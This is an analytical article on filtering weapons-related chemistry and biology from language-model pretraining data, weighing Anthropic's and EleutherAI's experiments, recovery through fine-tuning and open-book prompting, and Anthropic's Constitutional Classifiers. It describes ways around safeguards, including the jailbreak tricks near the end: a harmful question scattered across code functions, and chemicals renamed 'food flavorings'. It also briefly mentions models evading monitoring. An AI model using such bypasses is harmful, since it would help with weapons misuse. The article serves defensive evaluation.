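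- They did not say what share of the documents, or of the text, the filter removed at 0.939 or at any other threshold.
- They did not describe the size of the larger pool or the documents that replaced the flagged ones.
- They did not say which parts of WMDP they used. According to Li and colleagues, the published test has 3,668 questions. Of these, 1,273 are on biology and 408 on chemistry, as *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a safety evaluation of one of Amazon's models, reports. The rest are on cybersecurity, which the filter did not target.
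- They did not give separate results for biology and chemistry, so the drop could have come mostly from one of them.
- They did not say how many models they trained at each setting, or what the ±0.4 measures.

The share of documents removed may be the most important of these. A filter that achieved the same drop by removing one document in a thousand would be much more precise than one that removed one in twelve, as EleutherAI's blocklist did, and less likely to cause damage that the tests did not pick up. EleutherAI acknowledged that its filters removed a significant amount of data, which might affect its models in ways standard tests would miss. Without the figure, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's filter carried a similar risk.

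The meaning of the ±0.4 is also uncertain. If the researchers used all 1,681 biology and chemistry questions, an accuracy of 33.7% would have a standard error (the typical variation due to chance) of about 1.2 points because the number of questions is limited. Even with all 3,668 questions, it would be about 0.8. The ±0.4 therefore probably measures something narrower, such as the variation between repeated training runs or repeated tests on the same questions. The difference between the two models in a pair is more reliable than either accuracy because both answered the same questions, but how much more reliable depends on how often they disagreed.

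Without the model size, it is hard to extend the result to larger models. A larger model trained on more text might learn the same facts from scattered mentions that the filter leaves in, or filtering might reduce its knowledge more because it would otherwise have learned more. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a thread of short online posts, O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's results as broadly matching those of the EleutherAI project, whose filtering work he had led. He also called for fully transparent public research on pretraining, and was especially keen to study how the effect of filtering changes as models grow.

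## How much is a 33% reduction?

Anthropic's headline figure of 33% is the relative drop in accuracy above chance on WMDP. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model scored 5.8 points above it, a drop of 2.9 points, or 33% of 8.7. As a share of the unfiltered model's total accuracy, the drop is only 9%. Because the 33% is calculated from two small numbers, small errors in either can change it substantially.

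### The margin of error on the 33%

Chen and colleagues gave a margin of ±0.4 points for each accuracy but none for the 33%. If the two errors are independent, the standard formula for the error of a ratio gives one:

error ≈ (5.8 / 8.7) × √((0.4 / 5.8)² + (0.4 / 8.7)²) ≈ 0.055

The reduction is therefore about 33% plus or minus 5.5 points. The post does not explain what ±0.4 means. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 22% to 44%. If it is already a 95% interval, the range is about 28% to 39%. The two errors may also tend to go in the same direction, which would narrow the range, to about 1.5 points either side if they always moved together. Zero is far outside the range in all of these cases.

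None of them accounts for the chance variation in which questions are on the test, and ±0.4 is too small to include it. For comparison, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, gives 95% intervals of about ±2 points on WMDP's biology questions and more than ±4 on its chemistry questions.

The uncertainty in a comparison between two models depends on how many questions they disagreed on, with one right and the other wrong. If Anthropic used all 1,681 biology and chemistry questions, the drop of 2.9 points is about 49 questions. If the models disagreed on a tenth of the test, or 168 questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13, the square root of 168. A gap of 49 is nearly four times that. If both models were mostly guessing, independently of each other, they would disagree on about 735 questions. The typical chance gap would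 then be 27, and 49 would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance, about twice the typical gap. Two models with similar training data probably agree more often than that, so the effect is very likely real, but its size is less certain than ±0.4 implies.

### How much did the models know?

A simple model of guessing turns the accuracies into something easier to picture. Assume that a language model either knows the answer to a question or picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, then

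accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (accuracy − 25%) / 75%

The unfiltered model could answer 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model could answer 7.7%. Out of 1,000 questions, that is 116 and 77. The difference is 39 questions, but the filtered model's score would be only 29 correct answers lower, because it would still get about a quarter of those 39 right by guessing.

Real models also have partial knowledge. One that could always rule out two of the four options, but never choose between the other two, would score 50%, which the formula would convert to knowing a third of the answers. Some questions can also be answered from the options alone. When EleutherAI screened the biology questions for these, the three language models it used scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options, and there were 405 questions that all three got right.

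These giveaway questions can distort the measured effect of a filter in either direction. By Anthropic's formula, EleutherAI's blocklist alone reduced performance by 50% on the 405 giveaway questions and by 47% on the rest. With the second check added, the reductions were 34% and 51%. Familiarity with the subject may still help somewhat on the giveaway questions, since the filtered models did much worse on them than the unfiltered one.

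### A model that knew little to begin with

A model that knows the answer to about one question in nine is very weak on this subject by recent standards, and publicly available models score far higher. In the table below, the human, Claude and Gemini figures come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Llama figures from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the Amazon figures from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), and the Grok figures from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The GLM figure comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the developer Reflection compares its Beam model with other openly released models.

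| Model or group | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Human experts | Not given | 43.3% |
| EleutherAI's unfiltered model | 52.8% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without extended thinking | Not given | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not given | 79.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | About 82% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 | Not given | 78.2% |
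| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 85.3% |

The comparison is rough because the developers did not all give the test the same way. The questions have also been public since March 2024, so some newer models may have trained on them. Even so, the gap between 33.7% and these scores is too wide for these problems to explain.

Anthropic's experiment therefore can't show what the same filter would do to a model that knows the material well. If the filter removed a third of Grok 4.6's score above chance in chemistry, accuracy would fall from 85.3% to about 65%; if it removed 2.9 points, accuracy would fall to about 82%. The experiment fits both outcomes equally well. Even the larger drop would leave the model well above the human experts' 43.3%. Matching them would take a reduction of about 70% in its score above chance.

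EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored 52.8%, or 27.8 points above chance. Filtering with the blocklist alone lowered the score to 39.9%, a 46% reduction by Anthropic's formula, so a large proportional drop is possible even when the unfiltered model scores considerably higher than Anthropic's did. But EleutherAI tested only biology, its filter removed more than 8% of all documents, and its unfiltered model was still far from the top of the table.

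### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Chen and colleagues picked the 0.939 threshold after seeing results for several thresholds, so luck may have inflated the 33%. Suppose five thresholds all had a true effect of 27%, and each measurement had a standard error of 5.5 points. The largest of the five measured effects would be about 33% on average. Reporting only that one would overstate the effect by about six points, even if each measurement was done correctly.

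The actual bias is probably smaller than this. The thresholds removed different amounts of data, so their true effects should differ too. The researchers were also looking for a good balance between two kinds of score, not just the largest drop in one.

### What "no significant drop" could hide

Chen and colleagues did not report the smallest drop their harmless tests could detect, but we can estimate it roughly for MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Suppose there were 800 questions and the unfiltered model got 45% of them right. The standard error of each model's accuracy would be about 1.8 points. If the two models' errors were independent, a difference would have to reach about 4.9 points to be significant. The unfiltered model would be 20 points above chance, so the filter could remove nearly a quarter of that without causing a significant drop. The real test was probably more sensitive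 because both models answered the same questions. If they disagreed on a fifth of the questions, the smallest detectable loss would be about 3.1 points, or 15% of the score above chance.

MMLU as a whole has nearly 16,000 questions, enough to detect a drop of about one point. But most of them have nothing to do with chemistry or biology. If those subjects made up a twentieth of the test, a five-point loss on them would lower the overall score by only a quarter of a point.

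EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored 45.7% on MMLU, and its model filtered with the second check scored 44.7%. The one-point drop is about 5% of the unfiltered model's score above chance. EleutherAI described this as no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities, which is reasonable for a gap of one point. But to weigh filtering's benefits against its harms, readers need to know the largest loss consistent with the results. For example, "chemistry and biology fell by no more than 8%" would be much more informative than "no significant drop", which could describe an accurate test that found almost no loss or a noisy test that could have missed a larger one.

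### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

WMDP tests whether a model can recognise the correct statement among four. Making a weapon also requires planning a long series of steps, obtaining materials and working out why experiments fail. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) wrote that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. They suggested this might be because Li and colleagues designed the test to help develop unlearning methods, rather than optimising it to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

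Like Li and colleagues, Ho and Berg considered low scores on such tests more informative than high ones. This makes Anthropic's result hard to translate into risk. The unfiltered model already scored low, so it was probably of little use to an attacker even before filtering. A stronger model might score well above the experts even after filtering, in the range where scores are least informative about danger.

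They considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) substantially more informative. It tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory procedures, often from images as well as text. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while xAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%. Amazon uses VCT alongside WMDP, and its results on the two kinds of test can differ. Nova 2.0 Lite did better than the baseline on tests that depend on procedures, but scored slightly below the older Nova Premier on WMDP biology.

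Even a hard troubleshooting test only measures how well a model answers questions. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other models. Beam came first on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens and tied for third on the text-only part of VCT, but it came eleventh on two longer tasks in which the models had to use software tools to work with DNA sequences. Those tasks covered only ten sequences each, so the ranking is not very reliable, but knowledge scores were clearly a poor guide to how models did on them.

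Reflection also gave 20 people with no scientific training five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Half worked with Beam and half with a rival model, Kimi K3. Of the 20 plans, 17 scored zero, although both models had scored more than twice as high as human experts on the text-only VCT questions. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection cautioned that the study was too small for statistical significance. The results still suggest that a model can outscore experts on written questions and fail to help most novices.

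*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that a lower WMDP score does not show that a hazardous ability is completely gone, and that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory.

Studies in which people try real laboratory work with and without a model would be better evidence, but they are slow and expensive. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks them above tests like these but argues that the tests still have an important place. Anthropic had to compare many models trained with different filters, which is practical with a multiple-choice test but not with a laboratory study.

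### The case for the result

Chen and colleagues' result is modest, but it is the pattern a successful filter should produce. Their model did worse on WMDP but not measurably worse on MMLU, prose or code, whereas a model that was simply weaker because of poorer training data would have done worse on all four. They used a classifier small enough to run on the whole pretraining corpus.

The 33% may also understate the effect on the knowledge Anthropic most wanted to remove, because WMDP leaves out the most dangerous information, which the filter was designed to find. The researchers probably excluded WMDP's cybersecurity questions, since they described the result as a CBRN score. If they included those questions and filtering didn't change the scores on them, the overall drop of 2.9 points would mean a drop of about 6.3 points on biology and chemistry.

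Multiple-choice questions can also make a filtered model look more knowledgeable than it is. EleutherAI ran a second version of the biology test in which the model never saw the four options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable as its choice. Their filtered models did no better than chance on this test, but still scored about 34% on the multiple-choice questions without giveaways. If Anthropic's model behaved similarly, it lost more of its ability to recall facts unaided than the 33% suggests.

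Losing a third of the facts could also matter more in a long task than in a quiz. Suppose a task requires five facts and a model has a 90% chance of knowing each one. If those chances are independent, it knows all five 59% of the time. If filtering lowers each chance to 60%, that figure falls to 8%. In practice, a model that knows one fact about a subject usually knows others, so the true fall would be smaller. A model that can search the web could also look up the facts it is missing.

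## Would the missing knowledge stay missing?

Chen and colleagues ended their post by asking how much of the lost ability someone could restore by fine-tuning the filtered model on harmful text or by putting such text in the prompt. They did not test this. There was little to restore, since raising the filtered model's WMDP accuracy by 2.9 points would undo the whole measured effect.

Fine-tuning requires the model's weights or a service through which the developer lets customers train the model further, while putting a document in a prompt requires only ordinary access. EleutherAI tried both on filtered models it had built with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

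### Retraining a filtered model

The fine-tuning test simulated an attacker who had the model's weights and a well-chosen set of scientific papers. EleutherAI used 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had collected as examples of the knowledge WMDP tests, including papers they had used to write the questions. It trained its models on the whole set twice, for a total of 10,000 steps (separate adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens. It ran the attack four times, adjusting all the weights in two runs and only a small set of added weights in the other two.

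According to the researchers, none of ten earlier studies of this kind had gone beyond 3,000 steps. They reported that the filtered models resisted the attack for its full length, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections developers can add after pretraining. They used circuit breaking for comparison, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text and leaves them alone for ordinary text.

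The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia text, which contains little or nothing about biological threats. The models with circuit breaking soon recovered their knowledge, but the filtered models' scores did not change. By the standard that Deeb and Roger applied to unlearning, circuit breaking had only hidden the information, while filtering had kept the model from learning much of it.

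| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt | Some protection | More protection |
| Computer-generated text added to the prompt | More protection on average | Less protection on average |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | No change in scores | Protection soon failed |
| Fine-tuning on threat-related papers | Strong resistance for 10,000 steps | Much weaker |
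| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning on the papers, then giving the passage | Failed | Failed |

The researchers then tried teaching a filtered model false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers to include errors, and mixed the rewritten versions into the data for the last stage of pretraining. This slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack on multiple-choice questions, but often raised the model's scores on other measures. The researchers suspected that even false biology had made the model familiar enough with the subject to pick out likely answers.

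Resistance to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning is less impressive given how little computing the attack took. It ran for about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours, while pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 processor-hours on a slightly older type. EleutherAI acknowledged that 300 million tokens is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. It expected suitable text to be harder to get than computing power, since Li and colleagues reported spending more than $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and questions.

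This argument is reasonable for secret or highly specialised material but weaker for documents from the public web, because an attacker could run a similar filter over a web corpus and keep whatever it flagged. EleutherAI published its filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents its filters removed.

### Supplying the missing text

EleutherAI tested what happens when a model can read the information it never learned. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the threat-related papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question, while the open-book version added a passage containing the answer.

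The filtered models lacked specific facts but could still read a biology text and use it, so they did well on the open-book version. Circuit breaking was a better safeguard here because it interfered with how the model processed such text. Combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model on the papers and then supplied the passage.

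This weakness is more serious the more help the model adds. EleutherAI pointed out that a person with a search tool could find the same passage without the model, so the model might add little. That argument applies to EleutherAI's test, in which each answer was in a single abstract. It applies less well when a user needs help understanding a difficult paper or combining many of them, which the test did not measure. Anthropic has also raised the concern that models increasingly look things up instead of relying on what they learned.

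The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. EleutherAI suggested that such a company could connect the model to a database of the filtered material for trusted users, like vaccine researchers, but not for anyone else.

### Why EleutherAI's filter had a larger effect

It is uncertain whether Anthropic's filter would hold up as well, because its initial effect was much smaller. EleutherAI's strictest filter lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 12.9 points, compared with 2.9 for Anthropic's.

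Much of the difference comes from how much the unfiltered models knew. EleutherAI's scored 27.8 points above chance and Anthropic's only 8.7. Anthropic's filter removed a third of that margin, and if EleutherAI's had removed the same share, its model's accuracy would have fallen by about 9.3 points. By this calculation, about 6.4 of the 10 extra points come from the stronger starting model and the other 3.6 from EleutherAI's filter removing a larger share. This assumes that a filter removes the same share of knowledge from a model that knows a lot as from one that knows little, which nobody has shown.

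EleutherAI deliberately trained its models on more scientific text than usual so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology to do well on WMDP. In the last 50 billion tokens of training, about 23% of the text came from a collection of academic papers and another 7% from Wikipedia. If the unfiltered model learned many of its answers from research papers, a filter aimed at research papers could more easily remove that knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but EleutherAI did not test it.

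Its filter also matched the test closely. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers collected for WMDP. After a second check, the blocklist had 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two. Many of the terms were ordinary laboratory vocabulary, such as "bioinformatics" and "in situ hybridisation". On a labelled set of scientific papers and web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents with threat-related knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any.

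Anthropic trained its classifier to recognise content about weapons, a narrower target than the biology in WMDP. EleutherAI made its filter from the same papers as WMDP, which partly explains its larger drop in WMDP scores. The filter's effect on hazardous knowledge outside WMDP could therefore be smaller than those scores suggest.

Anthropic's result might also be less durable because the filtering had a narrow target. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of safeguards for models with public weights, concluded that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering seems to build lasting protection, while filtering out niche scientific topics does not. Weapons chemistry is arguably a niche topic within chemistry. But the review drew on only a few studies and described the results as sensitive to how developers filter the data.

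The amount of text removed may matter less than the choice of text. In the last stage of training, EleutherAI's strict blocklist removed 9.36% of the documents, and a gentler version removed 4.96%. Both models were trained with the strict filter in the earlier stage, and their scores differed by less than 2.5 points on both versions of the biology test.

EleutherAI's gentler version also replaced the removed documents with other scientific ones, and this did not noticeably restore the missing knowledge. If Anthropic's replacements included ordinary virology, they could have taught the model some WMDP answers, but EleutherAI's result gives little reason to think this was a major cause.

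EleutherAI ruled out the possibility that filtered models scored lower because the filter had removed exam questions along with biology papers, leaving them unused to multiple-choice tests. The researchers ran the blocklist over nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, then gave both the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on them. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

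The other explanations remain conjecture. Testing them would mean running both filters on the same corpus and training models of the same size.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Anthropic and EleutherAI both kept or discarded whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and the independent researcher Alec Radford removed only the unwanted words. Suppose a long article about growing vegetables has two sentences about treating food poisoning. A document filter must keep or discard the entire article, while a token filter can remove just those two sentences.

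The researchers tried two versions of token filtering. In loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each unwanted token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from reading the unwanted tokens.

The models were too small to show measurable skill at anything dangerous, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical ability while keeping ability in neighbouring subjects such as biology. Medicine is a much larger and more common subject than weapons development, so a classifier has far more examples of it to learn from.

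Filtering whole documents was imprecise. The classifiers found at least one medical token in about 77% of the training documents, but the document filter flagged only 18%, so it missed short medical passages in the rest. Only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so it also discarded non-medical text unnecessarily. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to their ability in biology.

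To measure the effect at different sizes, Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared each filtered model with the unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. After token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the compute.

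This large ratio corresponds to a smaller difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. Suppose, for example, that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A slowdown of 7,000 would then mean a loss about 1.56 times as high, and a slowdown of 30 a loss about 1.19 times as high.

The 7,000 figure is also probably an extrapolation beyond the models the researchers trained. They increased training text in step with model size, so compute rose roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and their smallest model therefore used about 900 times less compute than their largest. The figure of 30 for document filtering, which is closer to Anthropic's method, lies within that range.

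Other tests did show a large loss of ability. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Answers from models trained with token filtering were at most about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with document filtering named food poisoning but listed the wrong bacteria.

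Filtering also had to start early. When the researchers began filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective. A developer who wants to filter therefore has to decide before the training run begins.

### How quickly medical ability came back

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers and found document filtering much less durable than EleutherAI had. They compared how much text models with 1.8 billion parameters needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. A document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as a model treated with the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, while a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much.

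A later study of medical filtering, *DETER* (2026), found that recovery took very little text. In its largest models, with about 1 billion parameters, a filtered model matched the unfiltered one on medical text after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens. The researchers also tried suppression, which filters out medical text and also trains the model against it during pretraining. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the number used in pretraining, compared with about 0.0005% for filtering alone.

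EleutherAI reported strong resistance to an attack that used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the model's pretraining total. Even as a share of pretraining, that is over 100 times what the filtered model in *DETER* needed to recover.

The difference may lie in what the studies measured. Rathi and Radford used loss on medical text, as did *DETER*, and a model can lower its loss quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. Answering a WMDP question takes a particular fact, which the model may need to have seen in training. If so, the loss figures overstate how fast usable knowledge returns. The studies also differed in model size and subject, so testing this explanation directly would require applying both measures to the same models.

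### Would a more capable model need the missing documents?

The largest models in these experiments were far less capable than the models companies now sell, and the researchers disagree about what would happen at greater scale.

Rathi and Radford give the main evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In their experiments, the slowdown grew steadily with model size. An unfiltered model uses its extra capacity to learn more medicine, while a filtered one has much less medical text to learn from, so the gap between them widens. *DETER* suggests another reason to filter data for large models. A large model might have enough capacity to satisfy both ordinary training and suppression, and so keep its medical knowledge despite being trained against it. Removing medical text from the ordinary data reduces the conflict between the two.

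Filtered models in these experiments still improved at medicine as they grew, only more slowly, so a wider gap does not mean that the filtered model knows less in absolute terms. If a certain level of chemical knowledge is dangerous, a filtered model will eventually reach it, and the slowdown measures how much more compute that takes. With document filtering, a developer would need 30 times as much compute to reach the same level of medical ability, or somewhat more, since the slowdown grows with scale.

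One argument on the other side is that better models learn more from less data. No filter catches everything, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), whose removable-module method held up under fine-tuning about as well as filtering, raises the concern, among other works, that a sample-efficient model could learn the missing knowledge from a few mislabelled documents. Rathi and Radford likewise warned that filtering might get more effective as models grow to a certain size, then less effective beyond it. They called for experiments above 7 billion parameters, about the size of EleutherAI's models. The 2026 review of open-weight safeguards also considered it unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

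Rathi and Radford measured how much classifier errors matter by flipping some of the labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold to remove more text could compensate, but it made the models worse in general. Filtering may also be harder for larger models, because a good classifier depends on labels from a model that understands the subject well, and there may be no model much more capable than the one in training.

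*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality web text and found that sufficiently large models could extract useful information even from very noisy data. This evidence is indirect because the study did not test hazardous knowledge. Noisy text may still contain the facts a model needs, but a successful hazard filter removes them. The result bears mainly on the documents a filter misses, since a large model might learn from a garbled fragment that would be useless to a small one.

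A model might also infer the missing knowledge from the data that remains. In the online thread where O'Brien summarised the EleutherAI results, one objection is that a model without bomb-making instructions could still derive them from general knowledge if a user described the device without using the word "bomb". The review of open-weight safeguards cites research in which models drew conclusions that no single training document stated. To illustrate, a hundred documents that each give the distance from an unnamed city to a different known city together contain enough information to identify the unnamed city.

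This objection is strongest for knowledge that follows from general principles. People learn much practical laboratory knowledge by trial and error instead, such as which strain grows well or which step usually fails. Filtering out such details might therefore work better against a capable model than filtering out textbook science. None of these experiments tested this idea, because their models were too weak to deduce much.

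A capable model with a search engine could fill many gaps without deriving anything, which extends EleutherAI's open-book result to documents the model finds for itself. Rathi and Radford replied that filtering would still help, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to search and reason at length to produce a dangerous answer, which gives a monitoring classifier much more text in which to detect the purpose. This benefit would not apply to a stolen copy, which the developer cannot monitor.

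## Why did Anthropic prefer to check requests and answers?

Anthropic preferred checking requests and answers to filtering pretraining data as a protection against chemical and biological misuse. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at the company, explained why in a post on X that was circulating by late January 2026, about five months after Chen and colleagues published their results. He wrote that Anthropic had looked into filtering for these weapons and had not thought it was the right fit. In the short post, which contains no figures, Wei reports what Anthropic found when it tried filtering and predicts what would have happened if it had gone further.

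### What Wei claimed

Wei credited filtering with an advantage that is hard to get from other safeguards. A model that knew little about a dangerous subject could not help an attacker who jailbroke it or stole its weights. Chen and colleagues, who had tested filtering, had not mentioned theft, so Wei stated the case for filtering more strongly than they did.

He then reported that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively small effects on what models could do in those fields. He did not say how small the effects were, how Anthropic measured them, or on which models. He may have meant the experiment that Chen and colleagues published. Their 33% reduction in accuracy above chance was a fall of only 2.9 percentage points, which someone deciding whether a model is safe to sell could reasonably call small. If one of the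 strongest models lost the same share of its accuracy above chance, it would still score well above human experts on WMDP's chemistry questions, and its developer would still need all the other safeguards.

Wei wrote that broader filtering had mixed results on effectiveness. This also describes something Anthropic tried, but "mixed" could mean that the filter worked in biology and failed in chemistry, or that it worked in some training runs but not others. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds but did not describe a filter aimed at a whole field such as virology. EleutherAI did use a broad filter, and it had a larger effect on a model that knew more to begin with.

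Wei said that Anthropic could have made more progress with more research, but that this would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry from the training data, making models much less useful for science. Anthropic had apparently not built such filters, and the August 2025 results neither support nor contradict Wei's prediction. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of harmless abilities, but their filter removed only a third of the little their model knew about weapons. Removing most of a strong model's knowledge of weapons could reduce its harmless abilities far more.

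Wei was also unsure that a lower risk from weapons would outweigh the loss of help with beneficial research. Experiments could measure how much a filter reduces a model's scientific ability, but they could not show how to weigh a rare catastrophe against everyday gains in medicine. Anthropic sells its models, so it has a commercial reason to keep them useful to scientists.

Wei also predicted that filtering would become less useful as models did more of their own research with tools, such as web search, and relied less on what they had learned in training. He added that Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data as well" without gaining enough assurance against misuse, but did not explain whether he meant the pages a model reads while it works or the examples from which it learns to do research. Chen and colleagues reported no tests with tools. The best public evidence supports Wei's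 prediction, since EleutherAI's filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

Wei thought Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers gave strong protection, adapted more easily to different threats and were easy to update against new jailbreaks. Anthropic has published tests of the protection. The claim about updating follows from the design, because Anthropic builds the classifiers from a written list of rules that it can change. On his blog, the programmer Willison quoted the original researchers on how this would let them adapt quickly to new threats.

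In a footnote, Wei conceded that filtering might work better for other dangers. His examples were papers on AI control, the study of how to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to, and subjects with little or no legitimate use. Chen and colleagues had made a similar suggestion about research on deceptive AI. Tools such as web search may also matter less for these dangers. A participant in an online discussion of Wei's post pointed out that sabotage and evading monitoring depend on what a model can do without outside help. A model that searched the web for ways to deceive its overseers would leave a record of the search.

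### O'Brien's questions

Kyle O'Brien, who had led EleutherAI's filtering project, joined the discussion, speaking for himself. He thought accounts from inside AI companies could be useful, but he wanted more evidence before people changed their minds about filtering in either direction. Wei hadn't answered several of O'Brien's questions, but if he was drawing on the experiments that Chen and colleagues published, some of the answers were already available.

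| O'Brien's question | What Chen and colleagues had published |
|---|---|
| How did the loss of dangerous ability compare with the loss of neighbouring knowledge? | A 33% relative drop on WMDP, with no significant drop in MMLU chemistry and biology |
| Was the filter a simple word list or a process with several stages? | A finetuned classifier, chosen over two combinations of methods |
| Did Anthropic try to repair lost knowledge with extra training on safe data? | Not reported |
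| Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects? | Replacements came from a larger pool, with contents not described |
| Did it use textbook-style tests or longer tasks written by experts? | Textbook-style tests |
| Did it run these experiments or extrapolate from simpler ones? | It pretrained "medium" models from scratch |

Wei's prediction of the harm to science depends most on what Anthropic used to replace the documents it removed. O'Brien reported that his team avoided most of the damage to harmless knowledge by replacing the documents it removed with extra general biology. If Anthropic used ordinary web pages instead, its models would have lost biology that a more careful replacement could have kept, and Wei's estimate would be too high. O'Brien accepted that simple filtering would struggle to be precise, but he thought too little was publicly known to tell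 how precise a developer could be.

Other participants disagreed about why Anthropic had become less interested in the method. One thought Anthropic was more likely to have switched to approaches that cost less to scale up than to have repeated the August work on larger models and gotten the opposite result. Another claimed, without giving a source, that Anthropic had filtered some of Claude Opus 4's training data but had not conclusively brought the model below the ASL-3 threshold. OpenAI had negative results too, which O'Brien wrote in 2025 were hard to reconcile with his own positive findings and Anthropic's.

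O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid the harm to science. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and then split it into two versions. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might be useful up to the level of a first-year doctoral student. The other version would continue pretraining on the removed documents and be available only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists. This approach works best if only a small number of scientists need the sensitive knowledge and most of the risk comes from the general public. It works less well if students and doctors need the knowledge too, or if an attacker can pass as a biologist.

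One reply to O'Brien tried to give the strongest version of Wei's argument about tools. Even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, on a model of any size, and fine-tuning could not bring the knowledge back, the model could still find the information by searching the web and reasoning about what it read. To prevent that, the developer would need either a model that refused to use its tools this way or a classifier that caught it doing so, and either one would make the filter unnecessary.

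The argument works if the classifier that checks requests and answers never fails. If it misses one dangerous conversation in a thousand, a model without weapons knowledge may still do less harm in that conversation, because it has to find the information and put it together correctly. Filtering the pretraining data would then be a second layer of protection, although a weaker one when the model has good search tools.

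By the autumn of 2026 O'Brien had moved closer to Wei's view of tools. He now thought he had relied too much on the chatbots of 2025 when he suggested that a model adds little for someone who already has a search tool. He pointed out that he can write code himself and still gets a great deal of help from Claude models that run his experiments around the clock. He worried that his study had been too optimistic, and that companies releasing their models' weights were treating filtering as a complete solution. He wrote that aggressive filtering might work for a time but would not keep working as models improved. He called for research into methods that would also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt.

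### Jailbreaks and false alarms

The evidence for the classifiers is more detailed than anything Anthropic has published about filtering. In 2026 Anthropic described a second generation of classifiers that corrected several weaknesses of the first.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38% added | 0.05% |
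| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a bug bounty | None |

The first generation of classifiers had lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. But it used separate classifiers for requests and answers, and attackers could fool them when the harmful meaning was clear only from reading the two together. Some attackers scattered a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked like cooking advice to a classifier that saw only the answer. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased computing costs by 50%.

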